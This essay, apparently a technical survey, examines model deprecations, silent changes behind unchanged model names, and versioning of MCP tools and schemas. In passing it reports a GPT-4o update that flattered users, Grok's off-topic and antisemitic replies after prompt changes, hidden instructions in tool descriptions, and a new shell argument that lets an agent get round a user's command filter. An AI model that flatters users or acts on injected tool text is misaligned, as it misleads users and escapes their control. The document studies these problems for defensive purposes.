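| OpenAI | Specialised variants and image models | 3 months |
| OpenAI | Previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
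| Anthropic | Publicly released | 60 days |

OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. It gave GPT-5 users the full six months, from 11 June to 11 December 2026, but gave users of the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Those snapshots don't look like specialised variants, and OpenAI mentions no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period.

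Anthropic has shortened the notice it promises before retiring a model. In an earlier, undated version of *Model Deprecations*, it promised at least six months' notice and a guaranteed availability date at least a year after launch. It gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 in January 2025 and for Claude Opus 3 in June 2025. Since December 2025, every model with a new retirement date has had between 60 and 62 days. A deployer that planned around the earlier page would now have a third of the time it expected, which is about as long as Tursio's first migration took.

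The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* pointed GPT-5 users to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A team that had spent the summer testing GPT-5.6 Sol could still use it, but would probably face another retirement sooner than if it moved to GPT-6.1 Sol.

Deployers with fine-tuned models are worse off, because OpenAI shuts these down together with their base models. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.4 nano as the new base for fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 nano, which were due to shut down on 23 October 2026. On 1 October it announced that it would shut down GPT-5.4 nano too, on 1 April 2027. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs through the self-service platform.

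Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of serving old ones grows roughly in proportion to their number. It has promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models and hopes to make old models available again one day. Until then, preserving the weights does not help clients whose requests to retired models fail.

A request for a retired Claude model at least fails visibly, with a "not found" error. For Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic retires the undated alias together with the snapshot. The error can also affect people who never chose the model. Make, a company whose customers assemble automated workflows, warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow naming Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would stop working.

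A provider can also remove a model from its app and its API at different times. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after protests, and set 13 February 2026 for its final removal from ChatGPT, while keeping it in the API. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day.

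### Changes under an unchanged name

In each case below, the model or product kept its name while something behind it changed.

| Case | What changed | Who raised it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | The model, through further training | Users | 3 days until withdrawal began |
| Grok on X, May 2025 | System prompt | Users | About a day |
| Five Claude models, August–September 2025 | Serving software | Users | 56.5 hours to about a month |
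| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Harness | Users | 4, 15 and 34 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, August 2026 | The model's style and reliability | OpenAI, in an announcement | Intended to last |

OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o caused the model to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI said its pre-release test results had looked good, but the tests hadn't measured flattery. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a trial seemed to like it.

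On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and it started publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where outsiders can compare each version with the last. That July, Grok posted antisemitic replies for about 16 hours, which xAI again blamed on instructions added outside the model.

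OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately and publicly in 2026. The model had been in ChatGPT for four weeks when *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that it would become more reliable with facts and give more focused answers. Most users would probably welcome both changes, as they would a bug fix. But the model's name stayed the same, so anyone comparing answers from July and late August would need the announcement, or the dated log in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, to know that the model had changed.

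### Serving faults in Claude, 2025

Anthropic's September 2025 account, summarised by InfoQ (2025), describes three overlapping faults. The first sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The second, a wrong setting on one type of chip, corrupted the choice of tokens. The third was a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the hardware. It disrupted the step that shortlists the most likely next tokens and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

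The routing fault lasted longest. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) dates it from 5 August to 4 September, with its effect growing from 29 August. According to an unofficial summary, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, it affected 0.8% of requests at first. If it had affected requests at random, a deployer that sent 100 test requests on 5 August would have had about a 55% chance of including at least one affected request, and might not have recognised it. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.

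With this fault, a user whose first request went to the wrong server would probably be sent there again, so some people got one poor answer after another while others saw nothing wrong. The second fault could put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Anthropic describes the result as "a confusing mix of reports", and it thanked users whose detailed complaints had helped it isolate the bugs.

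Anthropic caught the problem with Opus 4.1 much faster. Willison (2025) reports in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that a faulty update to the serving software degraded some replies for 56.5 hours before Anthropic reversed it. He found the case notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. This helps explain why the other fault lasted a month, since a provider that receives such complaints every week has some reason to doubt them, and that doubt delays its response when they are correct.

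### Harness changes in Claude Code, 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April 2026, traces weeks of complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to three changes in the harness; the weights and the API did not change.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic announced the change in the product, and users could reverse it, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April after complaints that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The change was much like scikit-learn's changes to its defaults.

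The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save time and money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The harness was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The model kept working but increasingly lacked the reasoning behind its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. Two unrelated experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it, and finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic calls long-idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) uses them routinely. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, he says he has 11 open and estimates that he spends more time in old sessions than in new ones. Hyrum's law applies here too, since a user regularly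 worked in a way that the provider considered rare.

The third change came on 16 April, alongside the new model Opus 4.7. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm, but a broader set run during the investigation found a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Users of Opus 4.7 could easily have blamed the model itself, since they had no earlier experience of it to compare with. The product also got worse for users of Opus 4.6, who had changed nothing.

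Some outside evidence on this case comes from Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, described in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but that the symptoms fit the three causes. It also quotes a user who objected that Anthropic had published benchmark results and then changed the system prompt without telling anyone.

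### The limits of case reports

These cases can't show how often behavior changes under an unchanged name, because they include only what a provider noticed and chose to publish. A fault that made replies 1% worse for a week might never draw enough complaints to prompt an investigation. The pattern of users noticing faults first is also partly due to selection, since a fault that a provider's own tests catch before release leaves no incident to report.

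The accounts are also the only source for some important claims. Anthropic states that it never intentionally degrades quality because of demand, and no outsider can check this directly. Still, the faults it admits to are credible, because a company that wanted only to protect its reputation would be unlikely to publish so much detail about failures of its own testing.

### What a pinned snapshot protects against

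Developers often respond to such incidents by advising deployers to pin a snapshot. This advice is better than the incidents might suggest, because a deployer that called a pinned snapshot through the API and wrote its own harness would have avoided the changes to GPT-4o, Grok, Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol, which all happened in the companies' own products.

Naming an exact snapshot did not protect a request from the serving faults. In the worst hour, about one in six requests for claude-sonnet-4-20250514 went to the wrong kind of server. The choice of host mattered more than the form of the name, since less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's cloud platform were misrouted, according to an unofficial summary.

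Pinning a model also doesn't protect a deployer from changes to someone else's harness. The 2026 changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a package for building other agents on Anthropic's harness. The harness has its own version numbers. Anthropic fixed the memory bug in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code and had resolved all three problems by 2.1.116. Someone who read these numbers as SemVer would see only patch releases and expect little to have changed. Reddit users quoted by InfoQ also complained that Claude Code passed some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs. If they are right, a user who chooses Opus may still have some tasks done by Haiku.

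The advice is also limited because providers retire snapshots. A client that stays on a snapshot until it is retired faces one large change on the provider's schedule instead of many small ones. A client on GPT-4o, for example, would go straight to GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends. Package clients who postpone updates face a similar jump, but they can keep running the old version if the new one fails.

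### How often developers pin hosted models

Two studies by one research group searched public Python projects for calls that name a model by a moving alias. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) found such calls in 72 of 200 projects (36%). *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) extended the first study's detection tool and found them in 381 of 692 projects (55%). Using a moving alias was the most common of the nine bad practices the second study looked for, and it accounted for over half of all warnings.

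The rise from 36% to 55% doesn't show that developers became more careless, because the second study included less popular projects, whose developers may well be less careful. The first study required its newly collected projects to have more than 20 stars on GitHub (a rough measure of popularity), while the second accepted projects with three. The description of the second sample also contains an error, since 500 projects plus another 100, minus eight duplicates, makes 592, not 692.

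In a hand-labelled sample, the tool raised 97 warnings about unpinned models, of which 84 were right, and it missed 14 real cases. The 13 wrong warnings and 14 missed cases nearly cancel out, so the total of 15,100 unpinned calls may be about right even though many individual warnings are wrong. The share of projects with unpinned calls is less certain, because a single false warning is enough to count a project as unpinned. On the other hand, the tool reads one file at a time and can miss a model name kept in a separate configuration file.

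Both studies count a project if it has at least one unpinned call, so the other 45% in the second study haven't necessarily pinned everything, and some of the 55% may pin the calls that matter. The warnings are also very unevenly spread. The affected projects average about 40 unpinned calls each. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues attribute this to developers copying one alias throughout a project, and recommend routing all calls through one piece of code that rejects aliases.

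Checking whether a project pins its model now requires a list of each provider's model names. A rule that looks for a date would reject claude-sonnet-4-6 and gpt-6-astra, which their providers list as snapshots, and so would wrongly count projects that use them as unpinned. Many developers will also pin a model unintentionally by copying one of the new names from the documentation. A later study could therefore find far more pinned models even if developers paid no more attention to versions than before.

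## Version records of the tools that AI agents call

An agent's behavior can change even when its deployer pins the model, because the tools it calls are updated separately. Many agents reach these tools through MCP servers. The harness requests a list of tools from each server and adds it to the model's context. Each entry has a name, a description and an input schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts and their types. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments, and the harness passes them to the server.

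### Descriptions that the model reads

In an ordinary package, a maintainer can reword a function's documentation without affecting any program that calls it. But *Tools* (2026), a page of the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, describes MCP tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself. Because the model relies on a tool's description, changing the wording changes the tool's working interface, even when the schema stays the same.

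*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool accepted either the name or the code of the departure station. The agent called it directly and got every train between the two cities. After an update, the tool's description also mentioned another tool that could look up the codes. The agent then looked them up and searched for trains between just one station in each city, and its score fell from full marks to 5 out of 10. This happened even though both descriptions were accurate and every call that had worked before would still have worked. The update also added a price filter, so the new wording may not be the only cause.

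### How MCP versions its parts

| Part | Version label | When the label changes |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol | A date, currently 2026-07-28 | For incompatible changes only |
| The official Python library for building servers and clients | A SemVer number | As SemVer requires |
| A server's entry in the public registry | Any unique text, preferably a SemVer number | With every publication |
| A tool | None | Never |

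The Model Context Protocol (MCP) identifies each version by a date, which works like a SemVer number with only the major part. Under the protocol's versioning rules, every request declares which version it uses, and a server that doesn't support that version returns an error listing the ones it does. Features marked for removal normally stay for at least twelve months. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) announces that the protocol's maintainers will publish two releases a year, starting with version 2027-03-30. If every scheduled release gets a new date, whether or not it breaks anything, clients will learn less from the date than they do now.

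The Model Context Protocol registry has looser rules. Its guide recommends SemVer but allows almost any other text, except something that looks like a version range. A provider must give each publication of a server a unique version and can't change it afterwards. The registry uses the version only to sort entries and mark one as "latest", and it gives that mark to any version it can't read as SemVer. If a provider published "spring-fix" after 2.0.0, the registry would mark it as the latest version.

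A tool's definition has no version field. The software company MCProspero's *RFC 001* (March 2026), a design for handling outdated tool definitions, mentioned two active proposals related to the problem, but the July specification still has no such field. Providers can put a version in the tool's name, and the specification's examples of valid names include DATA_EXPORT_v2. This is close to Hickey's advice to rename whatever changes. In *Establish a versioning system for MCP tools*, the software company GitLab planned a more systematic approach that would support only the current and previous versions.

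A Model Context Protocol server that offers change notices should send one to subscribed clients when its tool list changes. The notice doesn't describe the change, so the client has to fetch the whole list again. The list also comes with an expiry time, which is five minutes in the specification's example. According to the proposal for expiry times, clients previously could not tell a list that changed daily from one that changed every second.

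Some providers reserve the right to change their tools. Google Cloud can add tools to its remote servers or remove them "at any time and without warning". MCP Toolbox for Databases, also from Google, follows SemVer, according to a preview copy of its *Versioning Policy*. Under that policy, renaming one of the project's ready-made sets of tools requires a major release, but a minor or patch release may rename the tools inside a set, reword their descriptions or change their inputs. SemVer allows this because the provider decides what belongs to the declared interface. OpenAI similarly classes changes in how its models respond to prompts as non-breaking.

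### The registry census

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined a complete copy of the public registry from August 2026, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Only 8,900 servers had more than one version, so changes couldn't be detected in the other 59%. Of the 8,900, 51.1% changed their description, packages or remote addresses at some point. The table shows the most common kinds of change.

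| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Server description rewritten | 36.4% |
| Package added | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 4.2% |

Kraishan reports that 40.6% of these servers had at least one "silent semantic" change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed. Most of the servers with such a change had rewritten their descriptions, and the method counts any rewrite as silent, even a corrected spelling mistake. These descriptions summarize whole servers and are not the tool descriptions that the model reads. Each change also came with a new version, because a provider can't edit a published record. The 40.6% figure therefore doesn't measure the kind of silent change that outside monitors look for in hosted models,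 where the label stays the same.

The 370 servers that moved to another host are more serious, because someone who had taken over a server could redirect its users in the same way. Kraishan doesn't suggest that this happened and calls most of the moves "surely routine migrations". Neither the registry nor its users can distinguish a migration from a takeover. A client that saved the old address would presumably keep calling the old host, so a move mainly affects clients that look the server up again.

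Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. Many providers were probably correcting a new entry, but a server that a user reviewed on its first day could easily have changed within hours.

Servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a serious warning from Kraishan's security scanner. This may not mean much, because the comparison doesn't adjust for the amount of code, and larger servers triggered more warnings. Only 56% of the warnings that Kraishan checked by hand were correct. The scanner found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions to the model, a much-discussed form of attack, though it would miss well-disguised ones.

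The census is limited mainly because the registry doesn't version tool definitions. The record format has no place for tool definitions, so none of the 72,606 records contains any. The provider of a remote server can also replace every tool at the same address without publishing a new record, so some servers counted as stable may have changed their tools completely. Some of the servers in the 51.1% also changed nothing that an agent would notice.

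### Compatible updates that let an agent do more

In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) installed and ran 604 releases of 39 server packages and compared their tool definitions. They found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema changed from one sampled release to the next. Every old call remained valid in 580 of these cases, but 412 of the 580 (71%) also let the agent send something new.

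One of them came in a server called Desktop Commander, which lets an agent run commands on a computer. In simplified form, version 0.1.34 of its command tool accepted these arguments:

```json
{
  "command": "string",
  "timeout_ms": "number"
}
```

Version 0.1.35 accepted one more:

```json
{
  "command": "string",
  "timeout_ms": "number",
  "shell": "string"
}
```

The shell is the program that interprets the command. Suppose a user has allowed the agent to run only commands that print text, with a filter written for the Bash shell. The filter would accept `echo 'done & del notes.txt '`, because Bash prints everything between the quotation marks. The Windows Command Prompt doesn't treat single quotes as quotation marks, so it would read the text after "&" as a second command and delete the file. The filter and the command haven't changed, but the agent can now choose the shell.

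Backward compatibility and limits on authority put opposite conditions on an update. Let *S* be the set of calls that the old schema accepts and *S′* the set that the new one accepts. The update is backward compatible if no old call is lost:

*S* ⊆ *S′*

Now let *V* be the set of values that an argument could take before the update, counting "left out" as a value, and *V′* the set afterwards. The agent gains nothing through that argument if no new value has appeared:

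*V′* ⊆ *V*

For the shell argument, *V* contains only "left out", while *V′* contains "left out" and every possible text, so the update meets the first condition but fails the second. The full definition considers combinations of arguments, because a schema can restrict how they are combined. The table applies these conditions to some common changes, for cases where the old schema rejected undeclared arguments.

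| Change | Old calls still valid | Agent can send new values |
|---|---|---|
| Optional argument added | Yes | Yes |
| Required argument added | No | Yes |
| Argument limited to fewer values | No | No |

Most new values, such as a higher limit on search results, are probably harmless. Ameur and colleagues therefore also counted arguments that "carry authority", meaning they can change what the agent acts on, where data goes, whose account it uses or how an action runs. A program that looked for suspicious argument names flagged 84 of the 580 compatible changes. The researchers confirmed 66 by hand and found ten more the program had missed, for a total of at least 76, or 13%.

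Two packages accounted for 62 of the 84 flagged changes, mainly because one added file-path arguments to 37 tools and the other added a server address to 15. None of the 84 came from MCP's official reference servers. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the packages, the flagged share ranged from 3.5% to 25.2%. The study shows that such updates happen in widely used servers, but it doesn't establish a rate for MCP as a whole.

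The researchers also checked whether eight MCP products, including programming libraries and agent applications, ask for approval again when an approved tool gains new inputs. They found no evidence that any of them does, although they couldn't determine what Claude Desktop and Cursor do. VS Code ties approval to an identifier made from the tool's name, so the approval remains valid after the inputs change.

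More frequent approval requests would have a drawback. The next table shows how many requests each of four rules would have produced for existing tools in the sample.

| When to ask the user again | Requests |
|---|---|
| Anything in the tool's definition changes | 2,004 |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 |
| The update could break an old call | 617 |
| An argument may have gained a new value (SchemaCaps) | 645 |

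SchemaCaps produces only slightly more requests than a compatibility rule, but for different updates. It covers all 412 compatible changes that widen something, and produces no request when an update only restricts an argument. Users might still start to approve requests without reading them. SchemaCaps also produces no request for 807 updates that changed only a description or title, so it would miss a rewording like the one in the train example.

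### How agents cope with updated tools

Liu and colleagues directly tested how updates affect agents. They started with 123 working servers and 201 tasks, such as planning a trip with several tools. Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the servers' developer, making one kind of change to a server's code in each round, with instructions to preserve backward compatibility and the original functions. Twelve models attempted the tasks with the original tools, then again after three rounds and after five. Another model graded the results from 1 to 10. The table gives the scores for five of the twelve models.

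| Model | Original tools | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 had started at almost the same level but lost only about 5%. The weakest models' scores hardly changed, perhaps because they were already so low with the original tools.

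Errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about a third, but badly formed calls didn't increase significantly. A schema check would therefore have caught few of the new failures.

Adding a tool did more harm than removing one, the reverse of what SemVer would suggest. Additions, which SemVer treats as compatible changes, lowered scores by an average of 0.96 points, while removals, normally breaking changes, lowered them by only 0.13. Rewording a tool's description lowered them by 0.81. However, the simulated developers were supposed to keep every function, so they mostly removed tools that nobody needed. Each server had also gone through several changes by the end, so their effects are hard to separate.

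Liu and colleagues also tried 50 genuine older versions of the servers. The agents did better after the real updates, with GPT-5.4 scoring 6.63 on the older versions and 7.56 on the current ones, although the researchers argue that the results confirm the harm. The most likely explanation is that they wrote the tasks for the current tools and kept only tasks that an agent could solve with those tools, so a change in either direction would tend to lower the scores. The experiment shows that an agent's success depends on which version of a tool it uses, but not that updates usually make agents perform worse.

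In the researchers' collection of 515 servers with published histories, providers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and removed another 22.1%. An agent that depends on several servers will therefore encounter changed tools regularly.

### Valid calls that change meaning

An agent doesn't always run a call as soon as the model has written it. A person may have to approve it first, or the connection may drop. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, show what can happen if the server's version changes in the meantime. Their main example uses two real releases of GitHub's MCP server:

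1. The server runs version 1.4.0, in which a new code repository is private unless the caller asks for a public one.
2. The user wants a private repository. The model reads the tool's description and correctly writes a call that contains only the repository's name.
3. While the call waits for approval, the operator returns the server to version 1.3.0.
4. The user approves the call. Version 1.3.0 makes repositories public by default, so it creates a public one.

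The model, the user and the server all followed the rules. The call contained a tool name and arguments, but did not identify the version whose description the model had read. The call would have been safe if the model had explicitly included the private setting. The change resembles scikit-learn's changed defaults, except that here a single request runs under a different default from the one in the description the model used to write it.

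The same thing can happen during a gradual update, when old and new copies of a server run side by side. Kim and Kang put two copies of each release behind software that sent requests to them at random. Whenever the model had read the new description and an old copy received the call, the result was a request for a public repository. Sending all of an agent's requests to the same copy prevented this. But the July 2026 protocol dropped sessions, and any copy of a server can now handle any request, which Model Context Protocol (2026) presents as an advantage. Operators who run servers this way will have to keep mismatched versions apart during updates.

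Rereading the tool list doesn't always reveal a change in what a tool does. DBHub, a server for working with databases, has the same relevant description in versions 0.22.2 and 0.22.6. In read-only mode, however, the older version carries out a certain call that changes the database, while the newer one refuses it. A change notice may not stop calls that an agent has already written. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote calls to an invented tool, and the researchers changed the tool's default while the calls waited for permission. The server announced the change, but all 12 waiting calls still ran with the new default.

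The simplest protection, exact pinning, is to run a call only on the version the model wrote it for, but this also stops harmless calls. In a test with six waiting calls, three would have kept their meaning on the other version and three would have made something public. Exact pinning stopped all six, and approving the whole release let all six run. Kim and Kang's method works out in advance what each call would do on the other version. It let the three safe calls through and blocked the rest, but someone has to prepare and review an analysis of each server's source code. The researchers arranged the timing in all these tests, so it isn't known how often such mismatches occur in normal use.

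### What "backward compatible" should mean for a model

SemVer's idea of compatibility suits a caller that keeps making the same calls. A program that sent two arguments yesterday will send the same two tomorrow, so the provider can keep it working by continuing to accept them. A model writes a new call each time from the tool's description and may never repeat an old one. A promise that old calls will still work is therefore less useful to someone who relies on an agent.

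Renaming a tool breaks a program that calls it by name, but a model can read the updated list of tools and use the new name. This makes MCP Toolbox's policy on renaming tools more reasonable than it first appears. But the harness is still an ordinary program, so if it blocks a dangerous tool by name and the provider renames the tool, the block no longer applies.

A more useful promise would be that agents will still complete their tasks as often as before and can't do anything new without permission. Whether the first part holds depends on the model. The same updates lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by almost three times as much as Claude Opus 4.6's, so a provider would have to name the models and tasks it had tested, which it can't do in a single version number.

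The second part is easier to put in a label, because a program can usually compare two schemas regardless of which model will read them. But if every new value required a major release, 412 of the 580 compatible changes in the SchemaCaps sample would have needed one, and users would soon ignore the warning. A rule limited to arguments that carry authority would produce far fewer major releases, but somebody would have to identify those arguments. It may be better to keep the current meaning of "backward compatible" and announce new powers separately. Browsers already do this with extensions. Ameur and colleagues point out that a browser disables an extension whose update adds a permission, whether or not the update is compatible in the ordinary sense.

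## Checks and rules that could support a version label

A browser can disable an extension that has gained a permission because the browser compares the old and new permission lists without relying on the developer to announce the change. Other checks could support version labels in a similar way, though they differ in which of a label's three uses they support: identifying an artefact, indicating that a new version is compatible, or justifying a client in skipping its own tests.

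### Version numbers computed from the interface

Elm's package manager compares the types in the old and new versions of a package and can then choose the new version number with the `elm bump` command. Nowak and colleagues note that Elm's type system lets a program detect every change to a package's interface. Rust's designers didn't plan for this kind of detection, so the Rust tool cargo-semver-checks looks for known kinds of breaking change and can miss others.

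Rust can generate documentation that lists a package's public items in a machine-readable form. Each rule in the tool cargo-semver-checks is a short query that compares these lists for two versions. For example, the rule for deleted functions looks for public functions in the old list that have no match in the new one. An earlier tool compared the structure of the source code instead, and it was hard to maintain because that structure keeps changing as Rust develops.

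The tool once stopped the maintainers of rust-libp2p, a networking library, from publishing a type that had lost an error-recovery property. Their discussion suggests they hadn't known the type had that property. Most of the other evidence is retrospective. The tool would have flagged the 470 faulty releases that Nowak and colleagues confirmed, if maintainers had run it before publishing. But using it is optional, and violations were still common in the 2026 sample of Rust releases.

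Lam, Dietrich and Pearce (2020), in *Putting the Semantics into Semantic Versioning*, distinguish two ways a version calculator can go wrong. An optimistic calculator misses breaking changes, so clients accept harmful updates. A pessimistic one raises the major number for changes that break no client's code, until developers start to ignore the warning. The Elm and Rust tools make both mistakes. They count the removal of a function that nobody calls as a breaking change, and they miss nearly every change in what a function does.

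Maintainers can make a calculator less likely to overestimate breaking changes by declaring a smaller interface, which Java's module declarations let them do. Lam and colleagues found that a declaration cut the number of methods open to clients in one JSON library from 575 to 36. In the logging library log4j, which is designed for clients to use almost all of it, the number fell only from 2,259 to 2,252. But changes to the hidden code can still break clients. When the researchers ran the tests of Yasson, a program that uses the JSON library, it called 87 of the library's methods, only two of which belonged to classes in the declared interface.

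The provider of a hosted model could compute a version number for its request and reply formats in the same way. Clients could then reliably tell whether their requests would still be valid. But the number wouldn't change if the provider replaced the model with a completely different one.

### Contracts and published reasons

Lam and colleagues want calculators to compare contracts as well as types. A function's contract states what its callers must supply and what it guarantees in return. Let *C* be the old version's contract and *C′* the new version's. The new version is breaking in either of two cases:

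- *C′* does not imply *C*, so the provider now promises less or demands more.
- The new code does not fulfil *C*.

A release gets a major number if it weakens the contract, a minor number if it strengthens the contract, and a patch number if it leaves the contract unchanged. Suppose a function promises to give the weekday for any date from 1900 on. Extending the promise back to 1800 would be a minor change, and restricting it to dates after 1950 would be a major one. A contract can also cover speed or the licence.

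This would make the version number reflect changes in behaviour, but only behaviour that somebody had documented. Version 2.10.92 of fontconfig, a library that selects fonts, began to reject empty filenames, and Firefox stopped displaying fonts correctly. The documentation didn't mention empty filenames until after this failure, when the maintainers changed both the documentation and the code to allow them.

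Few programmers write detailed contracts, so Lam and colleagues suggest inferring them from code or recorded runs. An inferred contract may describe whatever the old code did, including its bugs, and a comparison would then report fixes to those bugs as breaking changes. An early Rust tool, *semver-analyzer-llm 0.0.2* (Docs.rs), uses a language model to write a specification for each function, then compares the specifications mechanically and uses the model again for ambiguous differences. *Treating Run-time Execution History as a First-Class Citizen* (Kessel, 2026) proposes archiving a program's observed behaviour alongside its code, because Git preserves the code but the record of what the program did when it ran is usually lost.

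Lam and colleagues also propose that providers publish the reasons for each version number in a form that programs can read. A record might list the provider's checks and their results. A client could then decide whether to accept the release as it stands, test it first, stay on the old version, or accept all later releases automatically because the provider's process is good enough. This is one of the few proposals that would help with the third job, because it gives the client a reason to skip a check.

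The essay reports no trial of such records, but some providers already publish part of the information. Microsoft documented 77 breaking changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of .NET, its programming platform, and Lam and colleagues class 31 of them as changes in behaviour. Microsoft compiles these lists by hand, and a provider can't list a break it hasn't noticed. In a study by Mostafa and colleagues, documentation covered only 27.7% of the behavioural incompatibilities the researchers detected.

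### Generated tests and repairs

A client's developers rarely write tests for every call to a library, so Raj, Baudry and Costa (2026), in *BreakGuard*, had language models write them. BreakGuard finds each method in the client's code that calls the library and prompts a model to write a file of tests for that method. A test is valid if it compiles and passes with the old version of the library, and it detects a break if it then fails with the new version. The prompt includes the client's code but not the library's changes, so developers could prepare the tests before they plan an update.

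The researchers tried this on 89 real updates of Java libraries, all of which had made the client's existing tests fail. The table shows the results when each model was given the whole class containing the method.

| Model | Methods with a valid test (of 5,790) | Updates with a valid test (of 89) | Breaks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.8% | 31 | 27 (30.3%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22.4% | 34 | 20 (22.5%) |
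| GPT-OSS | 2.6% | 21 | 10 (11.2%) |

About two-thirds of the test files from GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder didn't compile, so most of the failures had little to do with the updates. When GPT-4o produced at least one valid test for an update, it caught the breaking change in 27 of 31 cases. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and each had only one attempt. An agent that could compile and correct its tests would probably do much better.

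BreakGuard might not do much better on behavioural breaks. Over all models and settings, 95.1% of the tests that detected a break stopped because a class or method was missing. Only 25 of the 3,566 tests compared a value from the program with an expected one. A tool could get expected values by recording what the old version returns, but it would then flag every intended fix, which is the oracle problem again. The trial also included only updates that broke something, so it can't be used to estimate how often generated tests would reject a harmless release. BreakGuard is cheap, though, at about $0.90 per detected break.

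*Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), from the team that reviewed 97 studies of breaking changes, presents BBCFixer, a tool for repairing a client after a test fails. In one example, a chatbot plug-in for coffee-shop polls called lodash, a JavaScript library, to get a random sample of three shops. The function returned three in version 3.10.1, but in 4.17.21 it ignores the requested number and returns one. The plug-in stored an empty list of shops, and six tests failed with errors that didn't mention lodash. The major version number had correctly changed, but that didn't help anyone find the cause.

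BBCFixer runs the failing test with both versions of the library and records what each call to the library returns. It ranks the calls whose results differ and takes the top one as the likely cause. It then searches the library's changes for that function and gives a short extract to an AI agent, which repairs the client. The filtering matters because the median diff between two versions in the team's benchmark was 115,866 lines long.

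The benchmark contains 100 behavioural breaks in Python and JavaScript projects. With two low-priced models, BBCFixer raised the average share of successful repairs by up to 17% compared with an agent that received no information about the update, and it needed up to 27% fewer steps per success. The gains came mostly from cases where the extract pointed to the right function.

Better tests raise *q*, the share of breaks that a client's checks catch, and repair tools reduce the work of dealing with each caught break. A client with both needs a reliable label less, though neither tool makes the provider's version number more accurate. Providers could also benefit by running tests from many known clients before they choose a number.

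### Fingerprints as versions of agent software

Agents rarely have contracts, and the wording of their output varies from run to run, so *Towards the Versioning of LLM-Agent-Based Software* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes versioning their behaviour. Chishti and colleagues describe the proposal as basing semantic versions on behavioural fingerprints, compact summaries of how a model behaves across a set of tasks. They object that it suits only developers who control the model's versions, since the provider of a hosted model can change it without asking the developers who use it.

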